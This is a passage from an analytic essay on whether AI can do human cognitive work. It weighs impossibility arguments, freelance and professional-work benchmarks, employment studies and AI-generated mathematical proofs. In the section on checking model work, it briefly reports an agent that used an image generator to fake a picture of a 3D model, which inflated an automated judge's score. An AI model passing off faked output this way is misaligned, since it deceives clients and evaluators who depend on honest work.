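Guerzhoy shows the consequence by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that networks can't learn to classify those photographs, though they already do. By the same reasoning, no machine could learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some distributions are unlearnable, such as one in which a secure code scrambles every answer, but human behaviour has a lot of structure that a suitable learner can exploit.

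Guerzhoy responds to a possible defence of the proof, which is that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling kind. He argues that people have little working memory and do such calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, the problem may become much easier. He concludes that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human behaviour unlearnable, but he doesn't claim to have proved it learnable.

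His objection defeats the theorem as a result about people, and the way children learn supports it. A child's brain, which van Rooij and colleagues are willing to treat as a computer, comes to behave as people do partly by observing them. It would fail on most other distributions, but it never encounters them. If the theorem covered human behaviour and every possible learning method, it would seem to rule out children learning to behave as people do.

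Even a repaired proof would leave much work open to machines. Such results describe how the required computation grows as n increases, but not when it becomes impractical. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that learning the mind piece by piece can't succeed, because joining the pieces would solve the whole problem. But the pieces might be learnable even if joining them is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues regard language and reasoning as too general to count as pieces, but checking a lease for missing clauses is much narrower than either.

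### Complex systems and unpredictable environments

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their impossibility claim on the unpredictability of people and their surroundings. They illustrate this with a gamble studied by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large crowd of players who each start with £100 will have about £13,000 each on average after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so that player ends with about 52 pence.

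A process is ergodic if the average over many cases equals the average for one case over time, and this gamble isn't. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic in a much more complicated way. A model's error on past data predicts its later error only if future data come from the same distribution. In an open environment they don't, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that low error in training doesn't guarantee low error later.

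The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will fail. People also learn from the past and then have to deal with a new tax law or an unexpected strike. If learning from a changing world made competence impossible, it would make human competence impossible too. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope because they are complex systems, but they would then need to show that nothing else can cope.

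Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a computer can't reproduce a brain's behaviour without an adequate mathematical model of the brain, and that nobody can construct one. But a chess program wins without a model of its opponent's brain, and an employer needs the work done rather than the worker's brain reproduced. In a footnote, Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering, provided someone reviews the output carefully.

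### The argument from similarity

Others argue instead from what brains and deep networks have in common. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that AI will eventually do everything people can do because "the brain is a biological computer". Iddo Gefen, a doctoral student in neuroscience, quotes this in a 2025 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times and calls it dangerously wrong. Gefen's main objection is that such comparisons distort our view of people, who feel love and curiosity and learn differently from AI. Even if this is true, it does not necessarily limit what a machine can do.

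Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, gave a more detailed version in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that the cortex is mostly a general-purpose learning system and acquires nearly all its specific skills from experience. With the missing steps filled in, the argument from similarity is:

1. The brain is a physical system, and a computer can carry out whatever computation it performs.
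2. Deep networks belong to the same class of system, since they too consist of many simple elements that learn by changing their connections.
3. Systems of the same class can do the same things.
4. Deep learning can therefore do whatever brains do.

The most ambitious defence of the first premise is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch specified a quantum computer because an ordinary one can't simulate quantum systems exactly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

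These are good reasons not to expect anyone to simulate a brain particle by particle. They matter less for the premise, which requires only that a computer can perform the brain's useful computations, and those probably don't depend on every particle. A worker can't predict an open environment either, and one more competent course of action is what an employer pays for. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the mind is entirely physical, so they can't object that it depends on something non-physical.

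The argument's weakness is that "class" is ambiguous. If two systems are in the same class when they can represent the same functions, deep networks belong with brains, but so does any ordinary computer with enough memory, including those that ran the rule-based programs Dreyfus criticized. Membership of such a large class is no reason to expect success. If systems are in the same class only when they can learn the same things from similar experience with similar resources, the third premise is nearly true by definition. But the second premise is then the point in dispute, and the differences in learning rules, memory and data are evidence against it.

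Cannell's view of the cortex has experimental support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, and the animals could use them to see. The map of angles was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, so the original wiring still mattered. The experiment is evidence that one kind of tissue can learn very different skills, and therefore that a general learning method exists. It doesn't show that backpropagation on text and images is such a method, or an equally good one.

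The first premise makes it very likely that some machine could do any cognitive work a person can do, unless thought depends on non-computable physics. It doesn't establish when such a machine could be built or at what price, just as the sun shows that fusion can release energy but not whether a particular reactor will work. This conclusion is easy to confuse with a second one, that today's methods will produce such a machine if given more data and computing power. The second conclusion depends on how well networks trained by these methods do the work and how quickly they are improving.

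## Evidence from paid cognitive work

By November 2026, the best AI system could complete about 40% of a fixed set of real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best system a year earlier. Studies of employment over the same period find much smaller changes. These findings are compatible because AI can learn to do many tasks without replacing many people.

### Tasks, jobs and demand

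Economists usually analyse automation task by task. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the standard model in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a programmer could write down complete rules for it. They predicted that computers would take over routine tasks and make people who do non-routine tasks more productive. In simplified form, their model is

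Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is the same work by computers, N is non-routine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The equation adds R and C, so a computer can directly replace a routine worker. N multiplies the result, so non-routine work becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper. If β is 0.5, N is 100 and R + C rises from 100 to 400, output rises from 100 to 200 and the value of an extra hour of non-routine work doubles.

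Non-routine tasks protect people from replacement only while computers can't do them. Autor, Levy and Murnane's examples of these tasks included medical diagnosis and legal writing, and language models now do some of both.

When a machine takes over most of a job, employment still depends on demand. Suppose a model halves the hours needed for a piece of work and the price halves too. If ε measures how strongly demand responds to price, the total hours of human work change by a factor of 2^(ε−1). Hours fall by 29% if ε is 0.5 and rise by 41% if it is 1.5. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American city branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them, and the total number of tellers changed little.

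### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced editor, for example, can recognize a dull paragraph without being able to state a rule for dullness. In 2014 Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had not taken over more work, since programmers can't write rules that nobody can state.

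Learning from examples removes much of this barrier. A network can learn from thousands of X-rays and the diagnoses that doctors gave them, even if the doctors can't fully explain how they reached them. In reinforcement learning, raters need only say which of two answers is better. But someone has to record the examples or give the ratings, so the barrier is now knowledge that leaves no usable record, rather than knowledge that people can't state. Hospitals keep their doctors' diagnoses on file, for example, but nobody records why a manager decided not to raise a problem at a meeting.

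### Two tests of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work with a definite product, such as a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the 1,320 tasks on their own work, and each task takes a person seven hours on average. Other professionals compare a model's product with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

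In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). With that many ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would have scored 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity. But the score doesn't measure how bad the losses were. A model could write the better report most of the time and still invent an important figure in one report out of ten.

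*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that people have already completed. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects include product design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

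| Date | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the first three figures. The last comes from a leaderboard dated 10 November, reproduced in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). With 240 projects, chance alone could move the last figure by about six percentage points either way. The next-best model on that leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 21.3%.

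Part of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham report that the earliest agents had an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their work. They also had larger budgets, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same spending, the cost would be about $360, not including the cost of checking the work.

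Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, though its settings differed between the two tests. The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, but length may not explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did not do worse on projects that took people longer. In July, models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

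The type of product probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides. Remote Labor Index tasks lean towards images, sound and 3D models, partly because the evaluators needed results they could inspect in a web browser. Neither benchmark is representative of office work as a whole.

Both tests also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The model gets complete instructions, never has to ask the client a question and doesn't work with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and they found that models did worse when given less context. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two of them led its general index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but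 the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that scores well on self-contained tasks is ready for a job.

### Longer tasks and compounding errors

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

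These two points determine the whole curve. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the odds of success are

(289 / t)^0.585

where 289 is the 50% horizon in minutes. The formula gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one. An employer who needs reliable results would therefore get a much less impressive picture from the same data than one who can accept many failures.

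Longer tasks are harder partly because errors compound. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 97% of the time independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of success is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

To succeed 90% of the time, the model would need to be 99.5% reliable at each step. If it instead caught and corrected 80% of its errors, its chance of success would rise from 54% to 89%. People also make mistakes in long tasks, and much of their reliability comes from noticing them in time.

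Compounding errors only partly explain METR's figures. If a fatal error were equally likely in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, so tasks of the same length must differ greatly in how hard they are for the model, which fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones. This unevenness is more extreme in the freelance projects, where the time a human needed did not predict failure at all.

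Time horizons have risen quickly, but METR's tasks no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of these tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, which many jobs lack, so even a reliable estimate would not mean that a model could do two days of any office worker's job.

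### Can we trace errors to the mechanism?

Models make mistakes that few professionals would. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Such errors may occur because models lack some mechanism that brains have. To test that explanation, a researcher would have to change only that mechanism and see whether the errors disappeared.

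Some errors can be fixed with better instructions because the network is already capable of doing the work correctly. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared after Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to avoid unusual characters, convert its files to images and inspect them.

The videos were probably eight seconds long because the agents used Google's video generator Veo 3, which makes clips of about that length. Brand and Burnham point out that an agent inherits the weaknesses of such tools, including Veo's trouble with text. Further training can also improve one skill and damage another. On a test of long office tasks by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse presentation.

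Other errors may depend on how a system works. In July the freelance agents used a computer by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. They could not properly playtest a game that runs in real time, possibly because they saw it only as a series of still pictures. Giving the same model a continuous view of the screen would test this explanation. If the model then succeeded, it would have needed faster perception, not dendrites or a different learning rule.

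Marcus's network that answered 1110 when it should have copied 1111 remains one of the few clear cases of an error that researchers can trace to the learning rule. For large commercial models, most of the evidence is only correlational. They all have fixed weights and similar training methods and data, so any of these could cause a failure they share. The models' rapid improvement on the freelance projects is evidence that missing spikes or dendrites did not cause the earlier failures, since nothing suggests that the newer models have either.

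### More code, less review

Software companies keep detailed records, so they offer some of the best evidence of how AI affects ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the company's code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

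The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then grew with further use.

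The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These estimates are probably too low if the gain grows over time. But the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

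The gain was about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The difference may arise because models lack the unwritten knowledge that people gather about old systems. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The company's reviewers could not keep up, because total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each. Software took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though this measure can miss gradual problems, such as code becoming hard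 to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar tendency in the code of 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the typical rate for those written with AI was 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared in an analysis that weighted contributors equally. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before such agents existed, so these people were already less thorough.

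More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is one step in making software, and when it takes less work, the remaining steps become the bottleneck.

### Firms, freelancers and young workers

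Companies have adopted AI faster than they have profited from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Among US firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey.

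Freelance work shows substitution sooner because a client who no longer needs a translator stops posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. This suggests that clients pay less for human skill when a machine can do the work adequately.

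Counts of job postings show larger declines. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites figures from the data company Vollna showing that writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025 and translation projects by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. A fall that broad may also have other causes, but Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

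New work has replaced some of what disappeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies have an interest in that conclusion. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers had more work than a year before and 15% had less. Clients had asked about 37% to fix or finish something AI had produced, and 29% to lower their rates because AI was cheaper. The survey covered only people who were still freelancing, so it may understate the losses.

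The strongest claim about employees is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. In their August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, though they found no widespread displacement. They suggest that beginners rely on textbook knowledge, which models have learned, while older workers have more knowledge from experience.

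Critics point to other explanations, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these influences, but a firm may still have cut junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Their result covers workers of all ages and predates today's agents, so it doesn't contradict a later decline among young Americans. That decline is well documented, but how much of it AI caused is uncertain.

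### Why a capable model may not replace a person

An employer may keep a person even when a model can do the task, often because the model's work has to be checked. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then overstated the success of two newer models by factors of about 2.3 and 2.9. One agent had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and discovering this required opening the 3D file.

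A model's differences from human cognition can make its output more work to check, even if they don't lower average quality. Because the model's failures are hard to predict from its successes, a manager may have to check everything. A more accurate model reduces this work only once the manager has good evidence of where it is reliable.

Liability is a separate obstacle to replacing human workers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. Where the law requires a licensed doctor or engineer to approve a decision, a company can't remove that person just because a model makes fewer mistakes, unless legislators change the rule.

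Organization and demand also limit substitution. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, even though its developers had the tools from the start, and it had to rebuild its review process in that time. Growing demand can keep people employed, as it did with the bank tellers.

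## Evidence from scientific research

Scientific research combines several kinds of work. AI systems can now prove some theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, but there is much less evidence that they can choose good questions or run open-ended projects. The tasks differ greatly in how, and how soon, a researcher finds out whether the work is any good:

| Task | What shows whether it went well | Typical delay |
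|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether the answer turns out to matter to others | Years |
| Forming a hypothesis | An experiment or a proof | Hours to years |
| Designing and running an experiment | Criticism from colleagues, and repetition elsewhere | Weeks to years |
| Analysing the results | The same analysis on fresh data | Minutes to months |
| Proving a theorem | A proof-checking program, or expert readers | Minutes, or months |
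| Judging what a finding is worth | Later research that builds on it | Years |

A system may fail at one of these tasks because it lacks a mechanism that brains have, because it lacks feedback, or because of a physical obstacle. If it succeeds once it gets a reliable score for its attempts, it lacked feedback. If a person would have to wait just as long for a cell culture to grow, the obstacle is physical. A missing mechanism becomes a likely explanation only when the system keeps failing despite plenty of feedback and no physical obstacle.

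### Proving theorems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Since then, models have solved several problems that were still open.

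Companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried, so readers can't tell from their successes how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked the 68 that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 open problems on his website. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit, a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

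Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Counting all attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
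| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 attempts at the other problems, and all failed. Success therefore depended much more on the problem than on luck. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved, and at least 97% of that money went to failed attempts.

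The requirement to use Lean may explain some of the failures. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, its written proof was 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could find the right idea for a proof and still run out of money before formalizing it.

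Some of the failures were also short-lived. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. OpenAI has not disclosed how the model behind that release works, so outsiders can't tell whether it has a new mechanism or just more training and computing time.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

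On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The model had received about 4,000 problems, so if these claims are correct, it fully solved about 6%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

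One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. The manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The usual estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, this bound is about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

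This result has a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error. OpenAI says it didn't obtain this result by its usual procedure. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

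OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. That is reasonable, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some of the unformalized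 proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. One contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 90% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have about a 73% chance.

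Independent checking has been slow. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) classified 38 selected results and initially labeled 19 as having a formalized main result. For some of these 19, the Lean code was available but the paper's checkers had not yet compiled it.

### What a proof checker can establish

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, someone formalizing a conjecture about prime numbers might mistakenly require each prime to be both even and greater than 2. No such prime exists, so any claim about all such primes is true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that has no bearing on the conjecture.

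In Epoch AI's test, Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had formalized itself, and a program checked that each submission proved exactly the given statement. In the October release, OpenAI supplied both the statements and the proofs. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues that as Lean code becomes easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes checking that it matches the intended mathematics. The paper's tool, LeanTrail, checks the logic with an ordinary program but relies on a language model to compare the meanings.

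A mismatch of this kind has already turned up in the best-known AI proof, the solution to the Navier-Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took 88 hours to find its solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs.

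*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) concludes that a formal check can be sound and still fail to certify the claim it accompanies. This can matter a great deal, as it does for a claim about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. There is a million-dollar prize for proving that the theory is mathematically well defined and predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first part.

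Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which they have not released. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties. His objection is to what the model proved rather than to the logic of the proof, and only people who understand the problem can judge whether the result is what the prize problem asks for.

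### Ideas, explanations and questions

Many of the new proofs develop ideas that people had already published. The Yang-Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw great complexity in Balaban's approach but no obvious obstacle. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is far off, because there is no comparable groundwork for it.

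OpenAI described ten earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company initially said that nobody had made progress on these problems for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

Human mathematicians also work mostly by combining known ideas, so the fact that models do this doesn't prove that they can't have new ones. A model that can draw on most of the literature and keep working through thousands of details has an advantage at combining ideas. The mass gap problem would be a better test of whether models can invent methods that the literature doesn't suggest.

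The model is not good at explaining proofs, which is a separate skill. The October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is very hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof has a Lean certificate, but apparently almost no one understands it yet. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found much of the manuscript unclear and complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining its relevance.

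The texts vary in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, but Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

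The writing is plausibly poor because training included too little feedback on how well it explains the mathematics. A computer can check millions of formal proofs during training, but only an expert can report whether an explanation helped, and that may take days of reading. If this is the cause, ratings from enough expert readers should improve the manuscripts. A proof that nobody can follow still settles a question, but other mathematicians can use little of it elsewhere.

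There is less evidence about whether AI models can choose questions. Erdős and Bloom chose the questions in Epoch AI's test. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the questions it answered in October, because those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. He considered only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. If the model chose the questions in these manuscripts, it may be better at finding questions it can answer than ones that matter. But another specialist might have considered more of the manuscripts relevant, and people may have chosen the questions.

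### Research without a clear score

Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is a program that scores each attempt. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) use one to automate computational research. One agent writes down a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, along with a plan and a list of criteria. A second agent carries out the plan, and can't adjust the hypothesis to fit the results because it is already on record. Other agents then remove features of the highest-scoring program one at a time to see which produced the improvement, and an auditor compares the finished paper with the data.

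The system found an optimization method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven control tasks it had not trained on. People working with a development version of the system also wrote a paper on a learning rule that does not use backpropagation. The paper received limited human editing before an artificial life conference accepted it.

Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous agents still consider too narrow a range of ideas. The agents also tend towards hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. This can trap an agent at a mediocre solution if every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design would be better.

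In hill-climbing, a lucky score can also look like progress, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. The same bias occurs when researchers report only the best match among many pairs of layers in two networks. The system can therefore test its final program on data that it didn't use during the search.

For many research questions, nobody can write a good scoring program. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

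A month later, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported much more success. Their automated researchers mitigated all ten of their target failures. Progress on a target failure is easy to measure, because a researcher can count how often the failure occurs before and after a change. A drop from 40% to 10%, for example, would indicate that the agent's approach is working. An agent with an open-ended question has to judge for itself whether an experiment addresses the question, whether another explanation would fit the results, and whether the answer is worth having.

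These are only two case studies, and the projects differed in more than how easily success could be measured. Still, both used artificial networks, so features missing from all such networks, like dendrites, can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. Scientific judgement could still depend on something brains have, such as the ability to keep learning from one's own projects for years. Researchers could test this by training a model on thousands of experts' verdicts on real projects. If its judgement became as good as the experts', the earlier models had lacked feedback. If it stayed poor, the case for a missing mechanism would be stronger.

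### Laboratory science

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the clearest success of deep learning in the natural sciences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

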